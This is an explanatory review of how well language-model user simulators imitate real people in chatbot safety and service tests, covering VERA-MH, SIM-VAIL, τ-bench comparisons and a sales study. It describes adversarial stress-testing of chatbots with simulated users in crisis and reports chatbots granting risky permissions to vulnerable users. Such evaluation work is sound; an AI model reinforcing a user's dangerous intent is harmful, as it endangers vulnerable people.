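# How faithfully language models simulate vulnerable users in long safety tests

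## What a simulated user is and what it means for one to be faithful

A simulated user, or user simulator, is a language model that writes the human side of a conversation with a chatbot. Developers and researchers use simulated users to test how a chatbot treats people whom a bad reply could hurt, such as someone thinking about suicide or someone whose suspicions are becoming delusions. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in crisis for one evaluation.

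Developers want to learn about real people from these conversations, although no real person takes part in them. According to *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), the method's validity depends on simulated users behaving like real ones. This resemblance is called fidelity. There are several kinds, and a simulated user can have one without the others.

### The three parts of the test

The simulated user talks to the chatbot being tested, called the target, and a judge, usually another language model, scores the outcome. A detailed example is VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), which tests how chatbots respond to suicide risk.

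A simulation starts with a profile, a written description of the person the model will play. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 profiles. Each combines demographic facts such as age, gender and money troubles with clinical ones: level of suicide risk, past suicidal thoughts, isolation, recent triggers, and how readily the person discloses any of this. Clinicians set the risk levels at 30% high, 30% medium, 30% low and 10% none. The team then assigned the other traits at random, had language models draft the biographies, and asked clinicians to check the results.

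Other teams define the simulated user by different attributes. In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) pair one of five psychiatric vulnerabilities with one of six intents, such as mania with a wish for permission to do something risky. Their framework, SIM-VAIL, ran each of the 30 pairings three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) simulate patients for a chatbot that helps choose antidepressants. They give each patient a medical history, a level of health literacy and a cooperative, distracted or adversarial way of engaging.

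The conversation then proceeds in turns, each consisting of one user message and the chatbot's reply. Before each message, the simulator receives the profile and the conversation so far. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, writes this as $\hat{u}_t \sim S(\cdot \mid \pi, h_t)$. Given a profile $\pi$ and a history $h_t$, the simulator $S$ assigns probabilities to possible next messages, and the program draws one of them, $\hat{u}_t$. The target chatbot receives the messages but never the profile. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, also hide the user's goal from the assistant, reasoning that real people seldom spell out what they want at the start.

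Tests differ in how they end a conversation. For VERA-MH, Belli and colleagues recommend a cap of 30 turns and also tell the simulated user to leave if the chatbot seems to have nothing more to offer, which many simulated users did in apparent frustration. SIM-VAIL stops at 10 turns, or earlier if the model playing the user judges that it has elicited the failure it was probing for; the median conversation lasted eight turns. Suh and colleagues, who study general-purpose assistants, stop at five turns because 91% of the real chats in their collection are no longer than that. In τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, the simulator produces its stop signal only once it has reached its assigned goal, so, as Chen points out, the user can never give up. A short conversation may therefore mean that the chatbot failed quickly if the test is SIM-VAIL, or that the user saw no point in continuing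 if it is VERA-MH.

In the last step, a judge rates the conversation. VERA-MH's judge is a model that answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, with each answer determining the next question. The answers produce ratings on five dimensions, including whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, and guided the person to human help. SIM-VAIL's judge scores each turn as well as the whole conversation. Comparisons of failure rates have to account for this difference in unit, because one harmful reply in a conversation with twenty replies is a failure rate of 5% by reply but 100% by conversation.

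### An example

An invented profile might describe a 41-year-old woman, recently out of work and at medium risk, who has told nobody how bad things are and only hints at it. She starts by asking the chatbot for help with an email to her landlord about late rent. The chatbot drafts one. She replies that it looks fine, and that after this month it won't matter much anyway.

The chatbot notices the remark and asks directly whether she is thinking about ending her life. She says that the thoughts come at night and that she has no plan. The chatbot gives her a crisis line number and asks whether there is someone she could call this evening. She says she will call her sister, thanks the chatbot and leaves. The judge finds that the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it and offered help, and gives it top marks.

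That verdict depends almost entirely on the message in which she admits to the thoughts. A real person might have typed "no im fine, can you just fix the email", or closed the window. After a denial, the chatbot would have had the harder task of deciding whether to press her or let it go, and the test doesn't show how it would have coped. The simulated user's readiness to confess therefore helps determine what the test measures. It also affects the scoring, because when a user in VERA-MH denies suicidal thoughts, the judge can mark guidance to human care as not relevant, which removes the conversation from that dimension's percentages.

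### Why testers simulate

Researchers cannot ethically give a suicidal person a chatbot that may encourage suicide just to count how often it does. Shawon and colleagues add that many vulnerable populations are slow and difficult to recruit, even where recruiting them would be permissible. Suh and colleagues stress that simulation also lets a developer test a partly trained model before the public uses it.

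Belli and colleagues rejected using human actors instead because it raises ethical questions of its own, costs too much and does not scale. By comparison, a full run of VERA-MH on one provider's model cost them about $220 in May 2026. Weilnhammer and colleagues also worry that red-teamers, people who set out to provoke failures, may settle into stock strategies that make a chatbot fail quickly but reveal little about ordinary conversations. A language model told to provoke failures could fall into the same habit, so this is a weaker argument for simulation than cost or harm.

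Fixed scripts are inexpensive and put no one at risk, but they cannot respond to what the chatbot says. If the next scripted line thanks the chatbot for advice it never gave, the conversation stops making sense. Developers also tune their models, knowingly or not, to published questions, which then lose their usefulness for finding faults. Single-message scripts also miss problems that build up over a conversation. In SIM-VAIL, the judge's ratings of concerning behaviour tended to rise as conversations went on. Belli and colleagues note that people may mention suicide only in passing after many turns, and that a reply that is harmless in itself may do harm when the chatbot keeps repeating it.

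These are good reasons not to use real people, but they don't show that simulated users resemble real ones. The ethical limit that forces testers to simulate users also makes the simulation hard to check, because nobody may stage the real conversations needed for comparison. Clinicians rated the realism of Belli and colleagues' conversations, but the team questions what the ratings mean, because clinicians know therapy sessions best and people write to chatbots far more bluntly than they talk to therapists.

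### History: from rules to prompts

Engineers simulated users long before language models could hold a conversation, using hand-written rules. Shawon and colleagues recount that early medical programs generated patients' histories with state machines (a fixed list of conditions and rules for moving between them) or simple probability models. Designers could see and set every choice the simulated patient made, but the patient's behaviour was stiff and narrow.

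Simulated users built on language models have the opposite strength and weakness from earlier ones. A prompted simulator, an ordinary assistant model told to play a user, writes fluently about anything, but nobody sets its choices directly. They come from training that rewarded the model for being a helpful assistant. (Some researchers instead train a model on real users' messages.) The mental-health tests are very recent. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) had ten user profiles, none of them a young person, and reported that an earlier version of its simulated users was too direct and forthcoming to be realistic. SIM-VAIL appeared as a preprint in February 2026 and in *Nature Medicine* on 7 August, the date given in Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*.

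### Kinds of fidelity

Communicative fidelity is how closely a simulated user's wording, style and pacing match those of real people. Failures are easy to spot. The early simulated users in VERA-MH wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, described their states of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. Their messages became shorter after the model was instructed to match the profile's tone. The team took this as a sign that the model had understood the instructions, and it may well have, but shorter messages don't show that it wrote as people at risk do. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* objects to the usual check, in which a person or a model rates whole dialogues as realistic or not, because a single rating doesn't show which feature is unrealistic.

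Decision fidelity concerns choices: to agree, resist, continue or leave. The term is Chen's, from a study of sales conversations, and it has an exact definition. Let $\Phi$ be a procedure that sorts a user's message into a state, such as exploring, considering or resisting. A simulator has decision fidelity if, after the same history $h$, simulated messages $\hat{u}$ and real messages $u$ fall into those states in the same proportions:

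$$\Phi(\hat{u} \mid h) \stackrel{d}{=} \Phi(u \mid h)$$

Chen also sets a stricter requirement, that the proportions match separately among people who went on to buy and people who did not. The same reasoning applies to crisis conversations. Suppose a chatbot asks 100 real people and 100 simulated users about suicide, and 40 in each group deny having suicidal thoughts. If the real deniers are mostly those in greatest danger and the simulated deniers mostly those in least danger, the simulated users are much easier for the chatbot to handle than the matching totals suggest.

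The woman with the landlord shows that a simulated user can be faithful in style but not in choice. If her confession is in lower case, with no punctuation and a typing error, it may pass any test of style but still come sooner than a person with her history would have made it. A simulated user can also make a believable choice, such as refusing to discuss the matter, but express it unconvincingly in three polished paragraphs. For a safety test, errors of choice are usually worse because they change what the chatbot has to deal with. They are also the more likely kind if simulated users tend to be more agreeable, patient and forthcoming than people are. Chen cites *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) as documenting this tendency, which is known as over-cooperativeness.

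A simulator can get individual choices nearly right and still diverge from real users over a whole conversation. Trajectory fidelity is how closely simulated conversations match real ones in when disclosure happens, whether distress rises or falls, and how long the person stays. Chen's measurements deliberately exclude this. The simulator receives a real conversation up to a certain point and writes only the next message, so its earlier errors can't accumulate. In an actual test they do, because each simulated message becomes part of the history for the next one. For example, if real users have a 10% chance of leaving at each turn, about 12% remain after twenty turns. If simulated users have a 5% chance, about 36% remain, which is about three times as many, even though the difference of five percentage points is hard to detect in any one reply.

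Coverage is a property of the whole set of profiles. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) distinguish density matching, which gives each type of person the share it has in the population, from support coverage, which includes every type, however rare. Even a varied set of profiles can produce a narrower range of simulated users if the model plays some groups better than others. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that fidelity varies across demographic and dialect groups. Belli and colleagues say that their 100 profiles mainly reflect people in the United States, and the test exists only in English. They left out race and withheld names from the simulator because they feared the model would play a stereotype.

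Predictive validity is the match between failure rates found with simulated users and those found with real ones. It matters most to a developer deciding on a release, and simulated users can resemble real ones without providing it. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared results from simulated and real users on customer-service tasks. On tasks where chatbots never succeeded with simulated users, they succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where they succeeded about 60% of the time in simulation, they succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Simulation underestimated success on the first group of tasks and overestimated it on the second, so raising or lowering every score by the same amount would not correct them.

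### Stress tests and representative tests

How faithful a simulated user needs to be depends on the purpose of the test. A stress test looks for failures by making the user hard to handle, while a representative test mirrors ordinary use to estimate how often failures happen there. The University of Oxford describes SIM-VAIL as a stress-testing framework, which fits because its simulated users press for validation or permission until they get it or run out of turns.

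For a stress test, it hardly matters how common such users are. Paglieri and colleagues argue that rare people with extreme behaviour cause many of the critical failures, and that a population built to match averages will contain few of them. But the simulated user still has to be someone who could exist. If no one in distress would write the messages that made the chatbot fail, the failure may matter little in practice. A representative test also has to get the frequencies right, including how many users are at risk, how many of them hint at it rather than say so, and how many leave after the second reply.

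OpenAI's published tests are stress tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for an August update to ChatGPT, describes "adversarial user simulations" that react to the chatbot's replies. The company built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the same warning about its own difficult test sets. In the August simulations, the share of replies on self-harm that complied with policy fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but online experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses. The simulated users may have exposed a weakness that real users rarely encounter, or the online measurement may not have been sensitive enough to detect it. OpenAI said it would look into the disparity.

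The mix of user profiles alone can greatly change a failure rate. For example, a chatbot might fail 20% of high-risk users, 10% of medium-risk users, 2% of low-risk users and nobody else. Averaged over VERA-MH's mix of profiles, it fails 9.6% of the time. In a population where 1% of users are at high risk, 2% at medium and 7% at low, the same chatbot fails about 0.5% of the time. A tester who knows the real shares can convert one figure into the other. Paglieri and colleagues suggest something similar, that a population with full coverage can later be resampled to any target mix. But the conversion assumes the 20% figure is right, which is true only if the simulated high-risk users hint at their risk, deny it and leave the conversation as real ones do.

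## Comparisons with people playing the same part

One way to check a simulated user is to have a person play the same part and compare the two. Researchers can't safely do this with suicidal users, so much of the evidence comes from customer service, where adults can play the part without harm. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had 451 adults in the United States play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so differences between the conversations should come from whoever played the customer.

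Each participant read a short brief, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, chatted with the agent until the task seemed finished, and filled in a survey about the service. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, so the team could measure how much people differ from one another. GPT-5 screened the transcripts, and the team kept only those in which the participant had made a reasonable effort. This screening may have removed some of the terse, half-hearted customers whom language models imitate worst.

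### Measuring the gap

Zhou and colleagues compared behaviour under four headings. Communication style includes politeness, message length and how much it varies. Information pattern covers how much the user reveals and how soon, for example the share of the user's words in the first two messages. Clarification covers hedges, expressions of certainty and questions, including challenges such as "are you sure?". Error reaction covers frustrated or accusing language and changes of approach, such as offering an email address instead of an order number. Software counted all of these by matching words and patterns.

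Each behaviour then gets a Dice score, which compares the simulator's rate $M$ with the human rate $H$:

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

If a behaviour appears in 20% of human turns and 5% of simulated ones, the score is 2 × 5 / 25 × 100, or 40. Swapping the two figures also gives 40, so the score doesn't show whether the simulator does too much of something or too little. The score also compares only averages. If half of all customers say "please" in every message and the other half never do, a simulator that says it in every second message scores 100, even though it resembles neither group.

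The User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100, is the plain average of six numbers. Four are the behavioural scores, each an average of the Dice scores under its heading. The fifth measures how closely the model's survey answers match people's. For the sixth, the team sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, averaged the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers, and subtracted the result from 100.

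DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the 31 simulators, averaged 76.0 across six scores. People scored 92.7 when the team compared the human groups with one another, so that is the practical ceiling. The largest part of DeepSeek's shortfall, a little over two fifths, comes from communication style, where it scored 45.1 and people scored 87.4. On error reaction it scored 87.6, close to the human score of 93.5.

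The index gives all six parts equal weight, which may not suit a safety test. One part, communication style, includes the rate of long dashes, a habit of language models that hardly affects what a chatbot must handle. How early a user discloses something matters far more in a crisis conversation, but a simulator's error in that alone would barely change the index.

### What over-cooperativeness consists of

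GPT-4o, a common choice for playing users, shows the pattern. The Dice scores in the last column follow from the two rates beside them.

| Share of the user's turns that | People | GPT-4o | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| change course | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

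The simulated users' politeness is both frequent and uniform. People vary, and many treat the agent like a search box. In one pair of transcripts, the customer wants to return an air purifier and the agent asks for a name and postcode. The human participant types only those. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answers in full sentences and volunteers that it doesn't remember the order number. It later confirms the order, the item and the refund method in one message, with thanks. It finishes in three turns, while the person takes eight.

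The second element is this habit of supplying information before the agent has to draw it out. The agent then doesn't have to act on an incomplete request, which is a large part of what makes real customers difficult.

GPT-4o hedges twice as often as people do, but much of its hedging doesn't express uncertainty about the task. In one conversation, its simulated customer wants to exchange a luggage set, wonders whether they are cursed with bad luck, and says they are crossing their fingers, although the model's instructions are clear. By contrast, the human participant in the purifier task says "I am not sure" when the agent asks which order they mean, and the agent has to deal with that uncertainty.

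When the agent makes a mistake, simulators tend to change course politely, whereas people tend to object. In another pair of transcripts, the agent pulls up the wrong flight reservation. The human customer repeats "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologises, asks for help finding the right booking, and tells the agent to add three bags to a reservation that the agent has just said is for a different trip. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the rest, because the software counted changes of course in all messages, whether or not the agent had just made an error, and because GPT-5-mini changed course less often than people did in a smaller trial (8% of turns against 12%).

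The last element is inflated satisfaction. When GPT-5.1 filled in the survey for the same conversations, it rated the agent's resemblance to a human 1.11 points higher than the participants had, on a scale with a two-point range. It was also much more willing to use the agent again, but slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. The higher ratings therefore concern the experience of being served, which GPT-5.1 had only read about.

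Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, found a more extreme version of the same behaviour. They collected 2,124 conversations in which 146 people asked a chatbot for help with planning a trip, a meal, a gift or a course of study, and 1,856 in which GPT models played users with similar tasks. GPT-4o classified the conversations, and its labels matched a manual check on at least 89% of a sample. Simulated users gave positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations, compared with 25.1% for people, and promised to follow the advice in 95.6%, compared with 13.6% for people. Almost every simulated user was polite (99.8%), while 95% of the human conversations were neutral in tone. The simulated users also rated the level of detail in the chatbot's answers at 1.997 out of 2, while outside raters gave those conversations 1.873. People rated the detail in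 their own conversations at 1.651.

The human users in that study talked to chatbots from several companies, while the simulated users talked only to GPT models. Wang and colleagues checked whether this difference affected the results by separating the human conversations by chatbot, and the main contrasts remained.

Since the people in both studies were carrying out assigned tasks, the differences might partly reflect how people behave in experiments. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* avoids that problem by comparing seven simulators with 1,000 real chats in 16 subject areas, including mental health. The simulated users still gave more positive feedback, revealed more about themselves and expressed more joy than real users did. Detailed character descriptions made some of these differences larger. All three models tested both with and without a detailed persona moved further from real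 users in how much they disclosed when they had one. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told only that it was a human user and 2,102 when given a persona written for the situation. Safety tests rely on detailed profiles, and a model may simply recite the biography it is given.

### Effects on the result of a test

Zhou and colleagues argue that simulated users put the agent in an "easy mode". GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, and its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. The study didn't vary cooperativeness by itself, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from politeness, early disclosure or something else.

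An analysis of failures in *Lost in Simulation* supports the explanation. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers, matched for difficulty, and judged who was responsible for each failure. The agent alone caused 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. The customer alone caused 40.0% of the failures with simulated customers and 62.2% of those with people. People misread instructions, leave things out and comply only in part, and tests with simulated users contain fewer of the resulting failures.

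The simulators inflate τ-bench's success rates, which are only loosely connected to whether customers thought they had got what they wanted. The benchmark counts a task as done if the final database matches an expected state, but human customers considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check.

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini a more difficult user with a prompt that asked it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. Across 50 tasks, polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and emotional language fell from 1.3% to 0.7% despite the instruction to show frustration. The index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. Correcting one habit can therefore leave the simulated user less realistic overall. This test of one prompt and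 one model doesn't show that prompting can't work, and a prompt limiting politeness did reduce some of the errors in *Lost in Simulation*.

### Pushback from newer models

The simulators in these studies are now old, and newer ones are less reluctant to object. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took about 1,800 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, and stopped each one where the chatbot had challenged or endorsed a belief of the user's. A simulator then wrote the next message, and a language model judged whether the simulated and real messages each disputed the chatbot's reply.

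Among people who replied, 20.5% objected after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna objected 27.1% of the time in both cases. On a smaller set of conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 objected after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements. Like people, it objected more often after challenges, but both of its rates were more than twice theirs. Claude Haiku 4.5 objected less often than people. The claim that simulated users never object is therefore false as a generalization about current models.

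Compared with people, gpt-6-luna objected more often when the chatbot was judged to be wrong. After a challenge, it pushed back 21% of the time if a judge considered the chatbot's position correct and 49% if the judge considered it incorrect. For people the figures were 19% and 24%. When the chatbot endorsed a mistaken belief, gpt-6-luna objected 58% of the time, often disputing the belief it was supposed to hold. In one conversation, a user argues that nothing can ever fall into a black hole, and the chatbot partly agrees. The real user repeats the argument, while the simulated user explains what is wrong with it. The correctness labels also come from language models. A second judge found a somewhat larger effect in people, but it found the same pattern in gpt-6-luna.

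### Why a more capable model is not reliably a better simulator

Among OpenAI's models, the User-Sim Index rises with capability, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 71.2 for GPT-4o and 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Among Google's, the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, lower than GPT-3.5-turbo. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) similarly found that GPT-5 and a very large Qwen model were hardly more convincing as users than a small Qwen model, because their messages were wordy and full of qualifications.

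Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, attribute this to assistant training. Companies train assistants to give complete, well-organised answers without ambiguity or mistakes, whereas users type as little as possible, reveal their requests in pieces and phrase them badly. More training as an assistant can therefore make a model worse at playing a user. In support of this, they got better results when they trained a user model from a raw language model than from one already trained as an assistant.

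In *TRACER* (2026), a lack of human imperfections such as typing errors and unfinished sentences was one reason for more than 93% of the judgements that Gemini and Doubao models were not human. Information overload was a reason for at least 78%.

Capability still helps a simulator remember its goal, keep its facts straight and stay in its role, and Zhou and colleagues blame failures of this kind for the poor results of some small specialised models. The mixed rankings make sense if capability improves a model's understanding of the role while assistant training makes its portrayal worse, with the balance differing from company to company. Knowledge can also be a handicap. Huang suggests that gpt-6-luna reacts like an expert checking facts, although an instruction to use only what the user had shown removed just some of the effect. The instruction made the model less likely to correct its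 own character but no less likely to dispute a mistaken challenge.

### Relying on a chatbot's answer

A chatbot's bad advice does most of its harm when someone acts on it, so a simulated user should trust the chatbot about as much as a person would. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) tested this by repeating a human experiment called Rel-A.I. with language models in place of the 50 participants. In the original, people saw a question and only the beginning of a chatbot's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's", then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The published results give 15 reliance rates, one for each combination of five subjects and three levels of expressed certainty.

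People relied on confident answers 83% to 90% of the time and on unsure ones 6% to 15% of the time. The models were far from these rates. Qwen 0.5B always looked the answer up. Phi 3.5 relied on even the unsure answers 66% to 93% of the time. In a second version of the test, Wang and Hu measured the probabilities that larger models gave to the two choices. Mistral Small did best, with an average error of 22.5 percentage points. It matched people fairly well on unsure answers but relied on confident ones only 33% to 53% of the time.

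Many tests need only the differences between conditions, for example whether people trust a chatbot more on mathematics than on law. Mistral Small, the best simulator, had an average error of 8.3 points on such differences between topics, which is worse than the 4.6 points from assuming that topic makes no difference. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the experiment with new people would give an error of 3.5 points.

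Varied character descriptions again had mixed effects, cutting Phi's average error from 37.8 to 20.0 points but raising its error on differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2. The experiment covered only open models of up to 72 billion parameters and a single choice about trivia, so its results may not hold for the strongest current models or for trust that builds up over a conversation. Still, most of these models trusted the chatbot too little, which is evidence against treating over-cooperativeness as a single trait that raises trust along with everything else.

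Simulated users may be good enough for comparing chatbots even when they imitate individual people poorly. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries each talked to four models and ranked them, and GPT-4o then played each of those people in the same experiment. The simulated participants recovered the overall order of the four models, but they were poor at predicting what a given person would prefer, chose different topics and resembled one another far more than the real participants did. Such a simulation could help a developer learn which of two chatbots people prefer, but it could badly mislead one who wants to know how a particular kind of person will react.

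### From customers to people in distress

The main study used paid adults pretending to be customers. They had no money at stake, they could finish within a few minutes, and none were in distress. Nearly nine in ten spoke English as their first language. Their pay gave them a reason to finish the task, so they were probably more patient than real customers, and the measured gap may be too small. Chen's study, which used real customers who could leave, tests that possibility. Zhou and colleagues themselves warn that their findings may not extend to clinical or open-ended social conversations.

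*PRISM-X* comes closest to a safety conversation, because one of its four topics was the participant's own emotional wellbeing. But people discussing that topic typically sent each chatbot about five messages, and the instructions invited them to talk about managing stress or share good experiences, which is very different from a crisis.

The style of simulated users is the finding most likely to carry over to simulations of vulnerable people, because developers use the same assistant models, with the same training, to play people in crisis. The early simulated users in VERA-MH had much the same style as these simulated customers. Early disclosure probably carries over too, since it appeared both in role-play and in the comparison with real chats, and detailed profiles seem to encourage it.

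The size of these effects in a crisis is conjecture. The invented woman with the landlord ends her conversation by promising to call her sister. Wang and colleagues' figures make that ending look suspiciously tidy, but nobody has counted how often people in crisis make such a promise, and a direct question about whom to call tonight may draw more promises than a travel plan does. Customers' messages are also a poor model for how messages in a crisis should look. Someone desperate at three in the morning may write several long paragraphs, and a simulator adjusted to match people returning air purifiers would not reproduce that.

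The effect on failure rates is even harder to predict. Early disclosure, as in the landlord example, would make the chatbot look safer than it is. Simulated users would also make a test of delusions too easy if they corrected false beliefs as readily as gpt-6-luna did, although Huang gave the model no profile telling it to hold on to the belief. A simulated user who accepts every suggestion could have the opposite effect, by going along with a dangerous plan from the chatbot that most people would ignore.

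## Comparison with real customers who could walk away

The participants in Zhou and colleagues' experiment could be curt, impatient or confused, but they had no reason to abandon the goal in their brief. Someone playing a customer who needs a flight to Seattle never has to decide whether the trip is worth the money. Chen objects that comparisons with role-players therefore leave out this decision. A simulated customer could score 100 on the User-Sim Index and still accept things that real customers turn down, because the index compares it with people who had agreed to the goal in advance.

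Role-players get annoyed with a slow or mistaken agent, so they are still useful for checking wording and patience, but they can't show how interest fades. To study that, Chen used 2,790 conversations from a Chinese matchmaking company, in which a language model sold the service to parents acting on behalf of their adult children. A payment followed in 793 of them. These parents were spending their own money and could stop replying at any time.

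### How the comparison works

1. Chen sampled 374 conversations, about half of which led to payment, and cut each one at 30%, 60% and 90% of the parent's messages. Conversations with buyers ended at the moment of payment, so that later service messages couldn't give the outcome away.
2. The simulator, a Claude model, received the real conversation up to the cut and a profile of the parent, including facts such as the child's age, education and income. It then wrote the parent's next message.
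3. A language model labelled both the real next message and the simulated one with a stage: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4).
4. Chen subtracted the real stage from the simulated one.

The result is the depth bias. With $\Phi$ for the labelling procedure and $\delta$ for the stage's number, it is

$$D(h) = \delta(\Phi(\hat{u}, h)) - \delta(\Phi(u, h))$$

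where $h$ is the conversation so far, $\hat{u}$ the simulated message and $u$ the real one. In one of Chen's examples the real parent writes "Busy", which counts as resisting, and the simulated parent writes "How much?", which counts as considering. The depth bias is 3 − 0 = +3. If the two messages match in stage at the other two cuts, the conversation's average is +1. Chen then averages over all conversations with eventual buyers and all those with eventual non-buyers, and subtracts the first figure from the second to get the contrast between the groups.

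Both messages continue the same conversation, and the same model labels them. If the model overestimates interest in a particular conversation, it does so for both messages, and the subtraction removes the error. Errors that depend on a message's style don't fully cancel. A model that labels every curt message as resistance will find more resistance in messages from real parents, who are often curt, than in simulated ones. Chen had a DeepSeek model relabel 150 of the conversations and got a similar contrast, but the two models could share this bias, and no person checked the labels.

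### Fewer refusals, more deliberation

The simulator placed eventual non-buyers 0.40 of a stage too close to buying, equivalent to two in every five messages being one stage too high. For eventual buyers, the bias was only 0.09. Among non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. The parent was considering a purchase in 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones, and showed a decision to buy in 4.3% of both. The simulator therefore didn't overstate how often non-buyers decided to buy, but it made many who were backing away seem to be considering a purchase. Chen calls this the disengagement deficit. A DeepSeek simulator produced nearly the same contrast between non-buyers and buyers, 0.33 of a stage compared with Claude's 0.30.

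Chen revised the prompt to say that parents can be cold, stall, change the subject or not answer, and that the simulator shouldn't feign interest to be polite. Averaged over both groups, the bias fell from +0.24 to −0.04. But simulated non-buyers were still slightly too keen (+0.10) and simulated buyers were now too reluctant (−0.19), so the contrast between the groups hardly changed, from 0.30 to 0.29. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to act uninterested but not which parents should be uninterested, and that no prompt will fix this.

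### The trouble with sorting by outcome

That conclusion is too strong, because Chen's contrast would not be zero even for a perfect simulator. The simulator is given only the conversation up to the cut, but the sorting depends on what happened afterwards. Suppose 100 parents have had the same conversation so far. The next messages from the 50 who will pay show them considering (3), and those from the 50 who won't show them exploring (1). A perfect simulator has the same input for all 100, so it produces an even mix of the two kinds of message for both groups, with an average of 2. Its bias is −1 for buyers and +1 for non-buyers, a contrast of 2, even though its messages contain the same overall mix as the parents'.

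Statisticians know this problem from forecasting. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) compares two simulated forecasters, one who made the best possible use of the available information and one who always guessed far too high. Over all cases, the good forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the exaggerator's was 2.51. Among only the cases with the highest outcomes, the exaggerator had the lower error, 1.16 against 1.35. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives a supermarket example: every item that sold nothing on a given day had too high a forecast, because forecasts of average sales for stocked items are never zero. Both recommend grouping cases by the forecast, which exists beforehand, and then looking at the outcomes.

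Chen's figures for the three cuts look much as this argument would predict.

| Position of the cut | Bias for non-buyers | Bias for buyers | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| 60% | +0.43 | +0.28 | +0.15 |
| 90% | +0.50 | −0.20 | +0.71 |

More than three quarters of the contrast comes from the last cut, where buyers are only a few messages from paying but the simulator has no information indicating this. Every cut restarts from the real conversation, so errors can't accumulate in this design, though Chen attributes the rise to a failure that builds up over the conversation. The table also shows that the simulator made buyers too keen early on and too hesitant at the end. The small bias for buyers, +0.09, is an average of these opposite errors, so it doesn't show the near-exact reproduction that Chen describes.

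Sorting can't explain everything, because a perfect simulator's errors would cancel out over all customers. Only 28% of conversations led to payment. Weighting the two groups accordingly gives the original simulator a bias of about +0.31, so it did make customers too interested. The simulator with permission to lose interest has a bias of about +0.02. A good simulator with no knowledge of the future would produce an average that close to zero, with non-buyers a little too keen and buyers a little too reluctant. A simulator that is rude at random would do the same, and the contrast doesn't show which one this is. The prompt may have worked much better than Chen thinks.

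It is fairer to expect a simulator to match people within each group when its profile states the group, as VERA-MH's profiles state the level of risk.

Chen's smaller analysis provides stronger evidence. It groups 595 pairs of messages by what the sales agent had just done, which the simulator could see, so the objection doesn't apply. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real parents were considering a purchase, compared with 75.2% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were almost equal, at 3.5% and 4.7%. When the agent pressed for a decision, 18.9% of real parents and 10.7% of simulated ones resisted, but this difference is barely statistically significant and is one of a dozen that Chen tested. A company that tuned its agent on such simulated customers would learn to pitch more often than real customers' responses justify.

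### Leaving the conversation

In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen always cut the conversations just before a message that a real parent had sent, and the simulator had to write a message there too. The comparison left out the silence after a parent's last message, so despite its title, the paper didn't observe whether simulated customers walk away.

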